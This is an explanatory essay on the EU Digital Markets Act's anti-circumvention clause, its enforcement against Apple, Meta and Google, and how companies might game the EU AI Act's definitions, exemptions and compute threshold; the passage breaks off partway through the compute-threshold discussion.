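# The EU Digital Markets Act's anti-circumvention clause as a model for AI rules

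## What does Article 13 forbid, and why was it written?

Article 13 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a competition law for the largest online platforms, is an anti-circumvention clause. It forbids conduct that defeats the law's duties even where no specific duty names that conduct. The clause is relevant to people who write rules for artificial intelligence because those rules also rely on numerical thresholds and fixed definitions, and a company can respect both on paper while doing what the rule was supposed to stop. Article 13's eight paragraphs serve different purposes, and they are hard to understand without an outline of the Act.

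### Gatekeepers and thresholds

The Act regulates companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as gatekeepers because their platforms are a main route between businesses and users. Each platform must be one of ten types of core platform service: online intermediation (marketplaces and app stores, for instance), search engines, social networks, video sharing, messaging, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts seven gatekeepers in April 2026 (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft), with 23 core platform services between them.

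Article 3(1) sets three qualitative conditions for designation as a gatekeeper. Because a company's accounts don't show whether it meets them, Article 3(2) attaches a numerical threshold to each, and a company that reaches the thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper.

| Condition in Article 3(1) | Figures in Article 3(2) |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
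| Important gateway for businesses to reach users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| Entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all of these must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The duties take effect six months after the Commission lists the service.

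The Act uses user counts and turnover as proxies, or measurable substitutes, for a company's power over a market. Proxies make a law quick to apply, but they can cover companies that lack that power and leave out companies that have it. The Act therefore lets a company above the thresholds argue that, exceptionally, it lacks the power they imply (Article 3(5)), and lets the Commission designate a company below them after a market investigation (Article 3(8)).

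Cloud computing shows why the Commission needs that power. The major cloud providers told the Commission in 2023 that they did not meet the thresholds, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), and by April 2026 the Commission had designated no cloud service. Some respondents to its consultation blamed the definitions of "business user" and "end user", which make the thresholds hard for a cloud service to meet. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure anyway. A cloud provider can fall below the thresholds without cheating, because the number of users may be a poor measure of how much depends on it.

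### The duties, and the search for a way round them

Articles 5, 6 and 7 set out the duties. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from different services without the user's consent (Article 5(2)), or rank its own products above similar ones from rivals (Article 6(5)). It must let users uninstall most apps (Article 6(3)). A gatekeeper with a messaging service must make that service work with competing ones that request it (Article 7).

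Lawyers would call most of these duties rules rather than standards. A rule fixes in advance what is forbidden, while a standard states an aim and leaves its application to later judgement. Ordinary EU competition law uses a standard. It forbids the "abuse" of a dominant position, and an authority has to work out case by case what the market is, how strong the company is and what its conduct did. The Digital Markets Act drops most of this analysis. *Scare screens and dark patterns*, a commentary by the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz, describes the duties as "per-se rules", which the Commission can apply without defining a market or proving harm in each case. The gatekeeper also cannot defend its practice as efficient.

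A precise rule is easy to enforce but also easy to plan around, because the company can see exactly where the prohibition stops. *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge* (Franck and Peitz, 2023) names this problem after the arcade game in which a mole, once hit, pops up from another hole. A gatekeeper that must give up a profitable practice has a strong incentive to look for another with the same or a similar result.

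Hotel booking sites had already shown why such a clause might be needed. They used to impose price parity clauses, which stopped hotels from offering their rooms more cheaply elsewhere. Competition authorities in several member states ended the practice in whole or in part, and Austria, Belgium, France and Italy legislated against it. Franck and Peitz recount that other practices then appeared. Platforms moved hotels with cheaper offers elsewhere down the search results, or matched those offers by cutting the price shown to the customer themselves. They also shifted somewhat towards earning money from advertising. Amazon is a clearer example. It apparently removed its parity clause for American sellers in 2019 and replaced it with a similar "fair pricing policy". Not all of these changes are clearly evasion, since a booking site may have other reasons to sell advertising, but the pattern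 of replacing one restriction with another of similar effect is plain enough.

Broader drafting helps a little, but drafters can only cover the substitutes they can imagine. An Italian statute of 2017 voids parity *agreements* between hotels and third parties such as booking sites. Article 5(3) of the Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper to "prevent" businesses, by any means, from offering different prices elsewhere, so removing a hotel from the platform for charging less elsewhere breaches Article 5(3) itself.

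### Why the Commission cannot just update the list

An alternative to a general clause is to add a rule against each new trick as it appears. The Act allows this only within tight limits. The Commission must first carry out a market investigation under Article 19, with a report due within 18 months. It may then adopt a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, under Article 12. Article 12(2) limits such acts to seven kinds of change to existing duties, such as extending a duty from one type of core platform service to another, or from one type of data to another. To add a new duty, the Commission has to propose an amendment to the Act, and the EU's legislature has to pass it.

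The cloud sector shows how long an update can take. On 18 November 2025, alongside its two designation cases, the Commission opened an Article 19 investigation into whether the current duties address unfair practices in cloud services. Its report is due by about May 2027, and any change to the duties would come after that. Franck and Peitz raise the more basic objection that an update may only lead gatekeepers to look for new ways around the rules.

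The law makes updates hard so that companies facing large fines have a stable list of obligations. Recital 69, in the version the Council of the European Union issued before signature, allows updates only after a "thorough investigation" into the new practice. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles; they guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Article 13 has to make the list hard to evade without making it open-ended.

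### Article 13, paragraph by paragraph

**Paragraphs 1 and 2** protect the thresholds for gatekeeper status in Article 3(2). A company that provides core platform services may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" them to get round those thresholds. The ban covers companies that are not yet gatekeepers, because a company that split its services successfully would never become one. Suppose a messaging app with 60 million monthly users in the EU became two apps with 30 million each, both under the 45 million threshold. If the company did this to escape the threshold, the Commission could still designate it as a gatekeeper. Paragraph 2 lets the Commission demand any information it thinks necessary when it suspects such a split.

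Paragraph 1 prohibits only splitting a service, and only when a company does so "in order to circumvent" the thresholds. A company that divides a service for engineering reasons has not broken it. A company that deliberately held a service at 44 million users would also fall outside the paragraph, and the Commission would have to use its power to designate companies below the thresholds. Article 30 lists no fine for the split itself, but a company that withholds or falsifies the information needed to assess its designation risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover.

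**Paragraph 3** obliges gatekeepers to comply "fully and effectively" with Articles 5 to 7. Franck and Peitz dismiss it as a rhetorical repetition of Article 8(1), which already requires a gatekeeper's compliance measures to be effective in achieving the aims of the Act and of the relevant duty. That seems right, although the repetition does no harm.

**Paragraph 4** is the general ban, and the reason anyone would treat Article 13 as a model. It adds a broad standard to a set of specific rules. A gatekeeper may not engage in "any behaviour that undermines effective compliance" with the duties. The ban covers contractual, commercial, technical or any other behaviour, and expressly includes behavioural techniques and interface design. It doesn't list forbidden methods and, unlike paragraph 1, doesn't refer to purpose, although intention or negligence does matter when the Commission wants to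 impose a fine.

Read alone, those words could cover a very wide range of conduct, but Recital 70 limits them. It extends the duties to a practice of any form, but only insofar as the practice "corresponds to the type of practice" that one of the duties already covers. The Commission therefore has to name the duty that a gatekeeper's conduct undermines, and cannot object only that the conduct is bad for competition in general. Glade Michel Wirtz draws the same limit and sorts conduct into three groups: conduct the duties cover directly, conduct that escapes their wording but falls under Article 13(4), and conduct that may be harmful but falls outside the Act because the legislature has not addressed it.

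The firm's main example of the middle group is the "scare screen", a warning that frightens users away from a choice the Act gives them. Apple had to open the iPhone's contactless payment chip to rival payment services, and as it did so it warned publicly that those services could put the whole device at risk. The firm thinks this probably undermines the duty to give rivals access, even though Apple does provide the access. Recital 70 gives other examples for duties of this kind, including unjustified technical protection measures and unlawful claims of copyright over programming interfaces.

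The recital leaves open how closely a practice must "correspond". Franck and Peitz propose comparing the practice's effects with those the duty was meant to prevent, a test they call equivalence, but "correspond" could also be read more strictly, as referring to the practice's form. The choice between these readings considerably affects how much the clause covers in practice.

**Paragraph 5** deals with consent to the use of personal data. Some duties oblige a gatekeeper to share data with the businesses on its platform, and privacy law may require the user's consent first. A gatekeeper could formally satisfy such a duty while making that consent nearly impossible to get. Paragraph 5 therefore requires the gatekeeper to let businesses ask users directly, or to find another lawful way to comply, such as handing over anonymised data. The gatekeeper must not make consent harder for businesses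 to obtain than for its own services. Franck and Peitz point out that this is more an instruction on how to comply than a ban on circumvention.

**Paragraph 6** is a more concrete version of paragraph 4. A gatekeeper may not degrade a service for people who use their rights under the Act, or make those rights "unduly difficult" to exercise, for instance by presenting options in a slanted way or designing an interface that subverts free choice. Franck and Peitz would apply this paragraph to a platform that moves a hotel down its rankings because the hotel offers lower prices elsewhere. Drafters could write paragraph 6 because manipulative design was already familiar, and they included paragraph 4 to cover practices that were not.

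**Paragraphs 7 and 8** concern enforcement. If a gatekeeper circumvents a duty or tries to, paragraph 7 lets the Commission adopt a specification decision, which spells out what that gatekeeper must do to comply. The Commission has six months from opening proceedings, a third of the time allowed for an Article 19 report, but the decision binds only that company. Ordinarily the Commission can specify only the duties in Articles 6 and 7, but if it finds circumvention, paragraph 7 lets it specify those in Article 5 too.

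Paragraph 8 preserves the Commission's powers to find non-compliance and to impose fines and periodic penalties. The version published in 2022 mistakenly referred to paragraph 6, about degraded services, instead of paragraph 7. Franck and Peitz noticed the mistake in 2023 and traced it to a renumbering during the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2024) treated it as an obvious error in every language version, and the correction appeared in January 2025.

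The slip drew attention to a larger uncertainty about whether the Commission can fine a gatekeeper directly for circumvention. Articles 29 and 30, which govern non-compliance decisions and fines, list the provisions they enforce, and Article 13 is on neither list. On one reading, the Commission would have to issue a specification decision first and could fine a gatekeeper only for disobeying it, so the first attempt at any workaround would go unfined. Franck and Peitz reject this reading, arguing that the only sensible purpose of paragraph 8 is to make circumvention directly punishable.

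Franck and Peitz's conclusion is probably correct, but their argument is weaker than they make it sound. Article 8(4) uses almost the same words about ordinary specification decisions, where they only preserve powers that exist anyway. Recital 70 gives better support. If the duties "apply to" a corresponding practice, then circumventing Article 5 is a breach of Article 5, which is on the lists. The corrected cross-reference does not settle the point. The point matters because fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeating the same or a similar infringement within eight years. Franck and Peitz accept that, even on their reading, the principle of legality limits when the Commission may fine under such a general ban. That principle requires a law to let people foresee what conduct will be punished.

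### The older relative in tax law

Tax authorities faced this kind of circumvention long before there were digital platforms. Tax codes consist largely of detailed rules, and advisers design transactions that fit the wording of a tax relief and serve no other purpose. Many countries responded with a general anti-avoidance rule, a broad standard that covers avoidance the detailed rules miss. Germany has had one since its tax code of 1919, and the United Kingdom enacted one in 2013. A 2016 EU directive requires every member state to have one for corporate tax. Under the directive, the authorities must ignore an arrangement that is not genuine if a main purpose of it was to gain a tax advantage that defeats the object of the law.

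Article 13(1) follows that design closely. It depends on the company's purpose, and the remedy is for the Commission to disregard the artificial split and designate the company anyway. Under Article 13(4), the test is instead whether the conduct undermines a duty, regardless of purpose. The Commission therefore does not have to search company emails for motives, but an honest company loses the easiest way to show that it has done nothing wrong.

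The remedies differ too. When a tax authority disregards a sham, it can usually work out what the company would have owed without it and bill for that amount. A gatekeeper's duties govern conduct, and striking down a slanted consent screen does not settle what a fair one looks like. Somebody has to design the replacement, so paragraph 7 gives the Commission the power to specify it.

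## How is circumvention told from lawful change, and has the clause worked?

Platforms constantly change their prices, rankings and contracts, mostly for reasons unrelated to evading the law. Article 13(4) gives no method for telling those changes from evasion. Franck and Peitz proposed their equivalence test for that purpose in July 2023, two months before the Commission designated the first gatekeepers.

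### The three steps

The enforcer first works out what effect on the market the legislature wanted the duty to have, using the recitals, the legislative history and earlier competition cases. It then examines how the suspect practice affects the market, often with help from businesses that deal with the platform every day, and compares the two effects. Franck and Peitz accept that this comparison is ultimately a value judgement, since two practices rarely have identical effects and somebody has to decide which effects mattered.

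They reject the easier test of whether a practice appeared soon after the duty took effect, because gatekeepers will learn to adjust in advance and a clause that caught only visible reactions would weaken over time. Their own test still allows no efficiency defence, but it brings back some of the case-by-case economic analysis that the Act was supposed to avoid.

Their main example is Article 5(3), which requires platforms to let hotels charge less elsewhere. Suppose a room costs €100 on a booking platform that takes a 20% commission, leaving the hotel €80. If handling a booking through its own website costs the hotel €5, it could charge €90 there and keep €85, so both the hotel and the guest would gain. A price parity clause would require the hotel to charge €100 on its own website too, and at the same price guests will usually choose the platform because it is more convenient.

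Parity also protects the commission. If the platform raises it to 25%, the hotel must charge about €107 to keep its €80, and it must charge that price everywhere, so guests cannot avoid the increase by booking elsewhere. If a new platform charged 10%, the hotel could list rooms there for about €89 and still keep €80, but parity holds the price at €100, so the lower commission wins the new platform no guests. Article 5(3) is meant to protect direct sales and rival platforms, and through them to hold commissions down.

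### Four possible workarounds

If a platform demands exclusivity, the hotel may not sell elsewhere at any price, so the €90 offer disappears. Franck and Peitz treat this as plainly equivalent to parity. The platform doesn't need to put the demand in a contract, since a hotel that expects to lose its listing for selling elsewhere will behave the same way.

Ranking the hotel lower is a milder version of this. Suppose the hotel drops its direct price to €90 and the platform moves it down the search results. If 30 guests switch to the hotel's website, the hotel gains €5 on each, or €150. If it also loses ten other bookings because of its lower position, it loses €800 in revenue and will probably put its direct price back up. Franck and Peitz count this as circumvention too, even though the hotel can still set its own prices.

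A platform may demote hotels that charge less elsewhere without intending to. Many ranking systems favour hotels that turn a high share of views into bookings. When guests find a hotel on the platform and then book more cheaply on the hotel's own website, that share falls and the hotel drops in the ranking, even though the software never uses outside prices. A promise to ignore outside prices would not prevent this, and might do harm, because the platform may need those prices to correct the bias. Article 13(4) does not depend on purpose, so it could still cover an unintended demotion.

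Undercutting is harder to judge. The platform sees the €90 direct price and cuts its own price to €90, paying the difference out of its commission. The hotel still receives €80 for a booking on the platform and €85 for a direct one, so it has lost nothing by charging less on its website. Franck and Peitz see no circumvention if guests trust that website. They would apply Article 13(4) if the hotel has no useful website, because only rival platforms then put pressure on the commission, and undercutting can remove that pressure. For example, if a rival charges a 10% commission and the hotel lists the room there at €89, the large platform matches the price at once and the rival gains nothing from its lower commission.

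The same practice could then be lawful towards a hotel chain and unlawful towards an independent hotel. Franck and Peitz defend that result, arguing that a clause limited to practices harmful in every setting would catch very little. They are probably right, but the platform then faces a rule that varies from customer to customer. Portugal took the simpler course and banned undercutting outright from January 2022.

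Franck and Peitz clear only one of the four practices, a switch towards advertising. The platform sells prominent positions, at perhaps €2 a click, and cares less about where the guest books. Hotels keep their freedom over prices, and direct sales need not fall. In a footnote, Franck and Peitz concede that a *complete* switch would probably reduce direct sales, since a hotel that pays no commission has little reason to move guests to its own site. They still find it difficult to call this circumvention. The effects alone don't settle that case, and a view about which freedoms the duty protects seems to decide it.

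Effects can also suggest circumvention where there is none. After the German competition authority ended Booking.com's remaining parity clauses, more than half of hotels charged different prices in different channels, but commissions stayed the same. An enforcer who looked only at commissions might have suspected a workaround. The test needs a causal link between a particular practice and the result, because a duty can fail to achieve its aim even when everyone obeys it.

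### Fee rises and redesigned businesses

A marketplace that obeys Article 6(5) and stops ranking its own products above those of rivals may then raise the fees it charges sellers. Sellers would pass some of the increase on to shoppers, who may end up about as badly off as before. The logic of the equivalence test suggests that this is circumvention, but Franck and Peitz exclude general fee increases. It is hard to prove that the duty caused the increase, and a product category launched later has no earlier fee for comparison. The Commission would also have to decide what a fair fee is without a clear benchmark.

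Some fees can be judged against a benchmark. After the Dutch competition authority ordered Apple to let dating apps use other payment systems, Apple cut its commission from 30% to 27% for apps that did so. On a €10 purchase, that saves the developer 30 cents. If an outside payment service costs 50 cents (again an invented figure), leaving Apple's system costs more than staying. Franck and Peitz would treat such a fee as circumvention of Article 5(7), which forbids a gatekeeper from requiring app developers to use its own payment service.

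They also would not apply the clause to redesigned business models. A gatekeeper might take its own products out of the ranking and display them prominently beside it, or give up its own products and sign exclusive deals with a few sellers. Either change could steer shoppers much as the forbidden ranking did. But prohibiting either would require the Commission to act as a product designer, which they think exceeds its powers under Article 13. They would leave the matter to the legislature and, for some services, to a separate duty to offer fair access terms.

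This limit keeps the clause from becoming a general licence to regulate. Awkwardly, it also means that a gatekeeper with the money to rebuild its product may escape the clause, even though one that makes a small adjustment is exposed to it.

### Can the Commission fine a company under a general clause?

The principle of legality applies to the Act's fines because they resemble criminal penalties. Under the EU Court of Justice's case law, earlier judgments can help make a law's wording clear enough, but a court may not punish conduct by analogy, merely because it is similar to something the law forbids.

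That looks like a serious problem for Article 13(4), which covers practices because they are similar to forbidden ones. Franck and Peitz reply that the legislature itself openly extended the duties, so courts don't have to do so by analogy. They consider Article 13(6), on slanted choices and degraded service, even easier to defend because its terms are fairly concrete. In any case, a gatekeeper can raise the principle in its own defence when the Commission proposes a fine.

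Their reply is convincing for a hotel that drops down the rankings or a screen that scares users away. It is weaker for undercutting, because the answer depends on how good each hotel's own website is, which the platform may not know. The Commission can reduce the difficulty by explaining its view in advance during its regular talks with each gatekeeper. It can also find a breach without imposing a fine, so it could order the first company that tries a new workaround to stop, and fine it only if it carries on.

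Franck and Peitz argue that businesses and users, not only the Commission, could enforce the clause. They consider Article 13(4) and (6) precise enough to rely on in national courts, where claimants could seek damages or an order to stop the circumvention. They point out that national courts already apply the ban on "abuse" of a dominant position, which is at least as vague.

### What Article 13 did in the cases

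On 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the first gatekeepers had to comply, the European Commission opened five investigations. Its press release, *Commission opens non-compliance investigations against Alphabet, Apple and Meta*, cited Article 13 as well as the specific duties. All five investigations have since ended.

| Practice under investigation | Specific duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
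| Apple's limits on developers who point users to offers outside the App Store | Article 5(4) | €500 million fine, April 2025 |
| Meta's "consent or pay" choice on personal data | Article 5(2) | €200 million fine, April 2025 |
| Apple's rules on removing apps and choosing a browser | Article 6(3) | Closed in April 2025 after Apple made changes |
| Google Search's treatment of Google's own services | Article 6(5) | Fine, July 2026 |
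| Google Play's limits on developers | Article 5(4) | Fine, July 2026 |

Google was fined €890 million in its first Digital Markets Act penalty, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). Gehl (2026, *890 Millionen Euro*) reported that the total consisted of two fines.

Apple's case is the best one for examining how the clause works in practice. Article 5(4) obliges Apple to let developers tell their customers about offers elsewhere and conclude contracts with them, free of charge. Apple's new terms let developers link out of the app, but with only one link for each national version of the store. The link had to lead to the developer's own website and could not carry over details such as the customer's name. A warning appeared every time a customer used it. Apple also took a 17% commission on most purchases of digital goods in the following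 seven days, or 10% from small developers.

Apple had kept its old terms, which banned such links, and offered the new ones as an alternative. When the European Commission opened *Case DMA.100109* (2024), it asked whether two parallel sets of terms could undermine compliance "within the meaning of Article 13(4) or Article 13(6)". It answered that question in its final decision, *Case DMA.100109* (2025), without naming Article 13. The Commission held that each set of terms had to comply by itself, and that developers had no neutral choice when the new terms could bring an extra charge of €0.50 per yearly installation.

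Apple's main defence on the links was that "allow" means only "permit". The Commission relied on Article 8(1), which requires compliance measures to be effective, and asked whether developers could use the links in practice. In assessing the restrictions, it cited Article 13 once, in recital 99, where it relied on Article 13(4) to say that the process should not be "unduly difficult" for users. That phrase comes from Article 13(6). The Commission repeated it when discussing the number of links, the warning screen and the missing customer details, without citing Article 13. The Commission took some useful wording from the clause, but it found a breach of Article 5(4) and would very probably have done so without the clause.

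In Meta's case, too, the specific duty was enough. Meta had given Facebook and Instagram users a choice between letting it combine their data and paying for a version without advertising. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) attributes the fine to a breach of Article 5(2), because users had no equivalent service that used less of their data. Since January 2026, Meta has offered an option with less personalised advertising. Such choices matter because, according to the Commission, more than 45% of users at some gatekeepers refuse to have their data combined, and as many as 90% refuse in some cases.

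The Google Search case resembles the redesign that Franck and Peitz thought might fall outside Article 13. In its preliminary findings of March 2025, the Commission objected that Google showed its own services at the top of the results or in dedicated spaces with richer displays. The Act defines "ranking" broadly, as the relative prominence or relevance given to results, so the Commission did not need the general clause. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) therefore states its finding as a breach of Article 6(5), covering Google's shopping, flight, hotel and several other services.

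### After the fines

The Commission also ordered Apple not to do anything with an "equivalent object or effect" to the conduct it had condemned. This is an anti-circumvention clause for a single company, and it is easier to apply than Article 13(4) because the decision describes the forbidden conduct in detail. Apple had 60 days to comply before periodic penalty payments would begin, according to the text quoted by 9to5Mac, a technology news site.

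A year later, app developers were accusing Apple of breaking the order. In its *DMA Health Check*, the Coalition for App Fairness, which lobbies for them, accuses Apple of circumvention for keeping a deterrent warning screen and repackaging its fees as a Store Services Fee, a Core Technology Commission and an Initial Acquisition Fee. However, Apple had already used two of those names in draft terms in August 2024, before it was fined, and recital 40 allows a fee for first bringing a customer to a developer. Whether the new fees are equivalent to the old one therefore depends on what each pays for and how large it is. The European Commission was still assessing Apple's changes when it reported in May 2026.

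A related case concerns rival app stores on the iPhone, which Article 6(4) requires Apple to permit. In April 2025 the Commission took the preliminary view that Apple's terms breached this duty. Developers who wanted to use a rival store had to accept the Core Technology Fee and strict eligibility conditions, and users faced a confusing installation process. Here too Apple had granted the right and then made it unattractive, and the Commission again based its view on the specific duty. The case was still open in March 2026.

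Meta tested the threshold rules in a different way when it removed business users from Marketplace, its service for sales between consumers, and asked the Commission to release the service from the Act. The Commission found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 yearly business users in 2024 and took it off the list in April 2025. Article 13(1) would not have applied even if Meta had wanted only to escape the duties, because Meta had not split the service. The outcome still seems right, because the threshold protects businesses that depend on a platform, and Meta had reduced businesses' actual use of Marketplace as well as the number counted.

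The courts have not yet settled how broadly the clause applies. In July 2025, Apple and Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the decisions against them, and both cases were pending at the time of the May 2026 report. That report reviews a full year of enforcement without mentioning Article 13 or using the word "circumvention". The most likely reason is that the specific duties contain broad words such as "allow" and "prevent", and that Article 8(1) already requires effective compliance. The Commission may also prefer not to base its first fines on an untested provision.

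The clause may still have a deterrent effect, since nobody outside the companies knows which workarounds their lawyers advised against. But complaints of evasion have continued. Respondents to the Commission's 2026 review objected to "formalistic compliance tactics", and the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) concluded in *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) that six gatekeepers still probably breach the Act far too often. Some disputes are still being discussed. The campaign group Open Web Advocacy reported on 27 November 2026, in *Commission Responds, Declares Browser Competition a Digital Markets Act Priority*, that the Commission was discussing how rival browsers can compete effectively with Apple's Safari on iPhones and iPads.

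### What the Act reaches of AI

The Act's list of core platform services includes virtual assistants but not AI models or chatbots as such. The Act applies to AI mainly through services that the European Commission has already designated. When a gatekeeper adds AI features to its search engine or operating system, the duties for that service continue to apply, and the Commission discusses such changes in its regular talks with the companies. The consent rule in Article 5(2) can also restrict how a gatekeeper moves personal data from a designated service to a separate AI product. The Commission has said it will assess how that rule applies to new AI services as they appear.

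Access to phones may matter more. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies effective access to the same hardware and software features it controls through its operating system. In March 2025 the Commission adopted two decisions under this duty, specifying how Apple must open iPhone features to other makers' watches and headphones and handle requests for access. Apple has challenged both. Rival AI assistants also need access to phone features, and in July 2026 the Commission adopted a decision on AI assistants on Android, Google's mobile operating system.

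Gatekeepers must also inform the European Commission of planned acquisitions in the digital sector. They reported 36 in 2025, many of them in AI. Several were deals to hire a company's key staff, sometimes without buying its shares or assets. The Commission says the facts of each case determine whether such a deal counts as a merger under EU law.

All these duties concern competition and users' choices, and none limits how dangerous a model may be. They also apply only to gatekeepers. The Commission counted seven gatekeepers in April 2026, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them, so the duties did not apply to either company, however capable its models were.

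## Where can AI rules be gamed, and what protection do they already have?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. It regulates AI systems (products such as a program that ranks job applicants) mostly by their use, and general-purpose AI models (the underlying networks on which many products can run) mostly by their capabilities. A company's obligations therefore depend on which definitions its product meets, and the company can save money if its product falls under the less demanding rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 and add as much as 17% to development costs.

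### A taxonomy of avoision

Yew and colleagues study avoision, which is conduct that follows a law's wording but defeats its purpose. They include a tactic only if it avoids the AI Act in this way and makes economic sense for the company, and they sort the tactics into three tiers.

| Tier | Possible tactic under the AI Act | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: stay outside the AI Act altogether | Put a person or a simple rule-based program between the AI and its users, then argue that the product is not an AI system | When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get similar seeds that fell outside the definition |
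| Exemptions: qualify for an exception | Present commercial development as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
| Categories: accept the AI Act but land in a lighter category | Keep a model's training just below the threshold for systemic risk | Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that American environmental rules treated it as a light truck |

Yew and colleagues base much of their argument on precedents from other fields, and often from other countries, because the AI Act was still new in 2025 and they found little documented avoision of it. These precedents make it plausible that companies will attempt avoision, but they don't show which attempts would succeed, and no court had yet interpreted the AI Act.

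Having a program only advise a human, so that it arguably lacks the autonomy of an AI system, looks like one of the weaker tactics. The definition requires only "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among an AI system's outputs, so a program that advises a recruiter seems to meet it. Giving users ordinary software is a more effective tactic, because Recital 12 excludes systems that follow rules written solely by people. If a company uses AI to prepare an index in advance and users then search it by keyword, the program they use is conventional, but the index still contains any errors the AI made.

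### Research and open source

The AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", without clearly excluding commercial research. A company could class a project as research and later use its data or models in products. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer might hope to keep a powerful model outside the AI Act permanently by reserving it for its own staff.

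The European Commission has narrowed that gap in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which count a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope. A developer that used an unreleased model only to help design the next one would have a better case for being out of scope, because it could deny that this work was essential to anything it sold. The guidelines don't bind companies or the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

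Providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Yew and colleagues worried about "open-washing", in which a company claims this exemption while restricting the licence or withholding parts of the model. The AI Act doesn't define a free and open-source licence, which makes the claim easier. The guidelines, which came out a few weeks after their paper, address much of this concern. A licence doesn't qualify if it bars commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate one. A release also doesn't qualify if users must buy support to get access, or can reach the model only on the provider's own website alongside paid advertisements. A company can still release a model that few others can afford to run, which Yew and colleagues also regard as an abuse of the exemption.

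### Roles and stated purposes

Most duties for a high-risk AI system fall on its provider, the company that develops it and markets it under its own name. A deployer, which only uses the system, has lighter duties. Article 25 prevents some companies from avoiding a provider's duties by acting as deployers. A deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

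Both conditions leave some room for gaming. A deployer can steer a system with written instructions instead of retraining it, then argue that it has not modified the system, even if the effect is the same. A provider can describe the intended purpose so narrowly that customers who use the product in an obvious way take over the provider's duties. For example, if schools use a general chatbot to mark exams, which is a high-risk use, the chatbot's developer can say it never intended this, and each school then risks becoming a provider.

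The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, helps those schools a little. The original provider must supply a new provider with documentation, warnings about known failures and technical access, and risks a fine if it refuses. But it owes none of this if it "has clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system, and one sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do that.

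The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), relies on stated purposes elsewhere too. AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product can be high-risk, and under recital 7 the provider determines whether safety is the system's purpose. The legislature limited the potential for abuse by also covering systems whose failure would endanger health or safety. Similarly, the new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent covers systems built for that purpose as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. A company therefore can't escape the ban by marketing its product as a photo editor.

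### AI kept outside the EU

To prevent circumvention, which Recital 22 mentions by name, the AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output in the EU. A German employer can't avoid the law by paying a firm abroad to rank its applicants with AI. Yew and colleagues suggest a possible way round this, in which the firm's staff read the AI's scores and then send the employer their own recommendation. The output that reaches the EU then arguably comes from a person, although this argument is much weaker if the staff copy the scores than if they often depart from them.

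The guidelines leave less room to game the rules for models. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product for sale in the EU, the developer is the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly excluding use in the EU, but then the customer becomes the provider, so the Commission can always hold one of them responsible.

### The compute threshold

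The heaviest duties for model providers apply to those whose general-purpose AI models pose systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the AI Act uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

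The 2026 amendment did not change that figure. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, and Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local companies. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The figure appears unchanged as of December 2026.

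A low threshold makes gaming harder for the leading companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports a dispute about a proposed American cutoff at the same level. Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, considers the cutoff a burden on smaller developers. Leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, and no company can hide a hundredfold difference with clever accounting. Developers close to the threshold are the most tempted to game it. Raising it towards the level of the leading models would spare many small companies, but it would also leave the largest ones close enough to game it.

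How close a model comes to the threshold depends on what its provider counts. A common estimate is that training takes six operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold.

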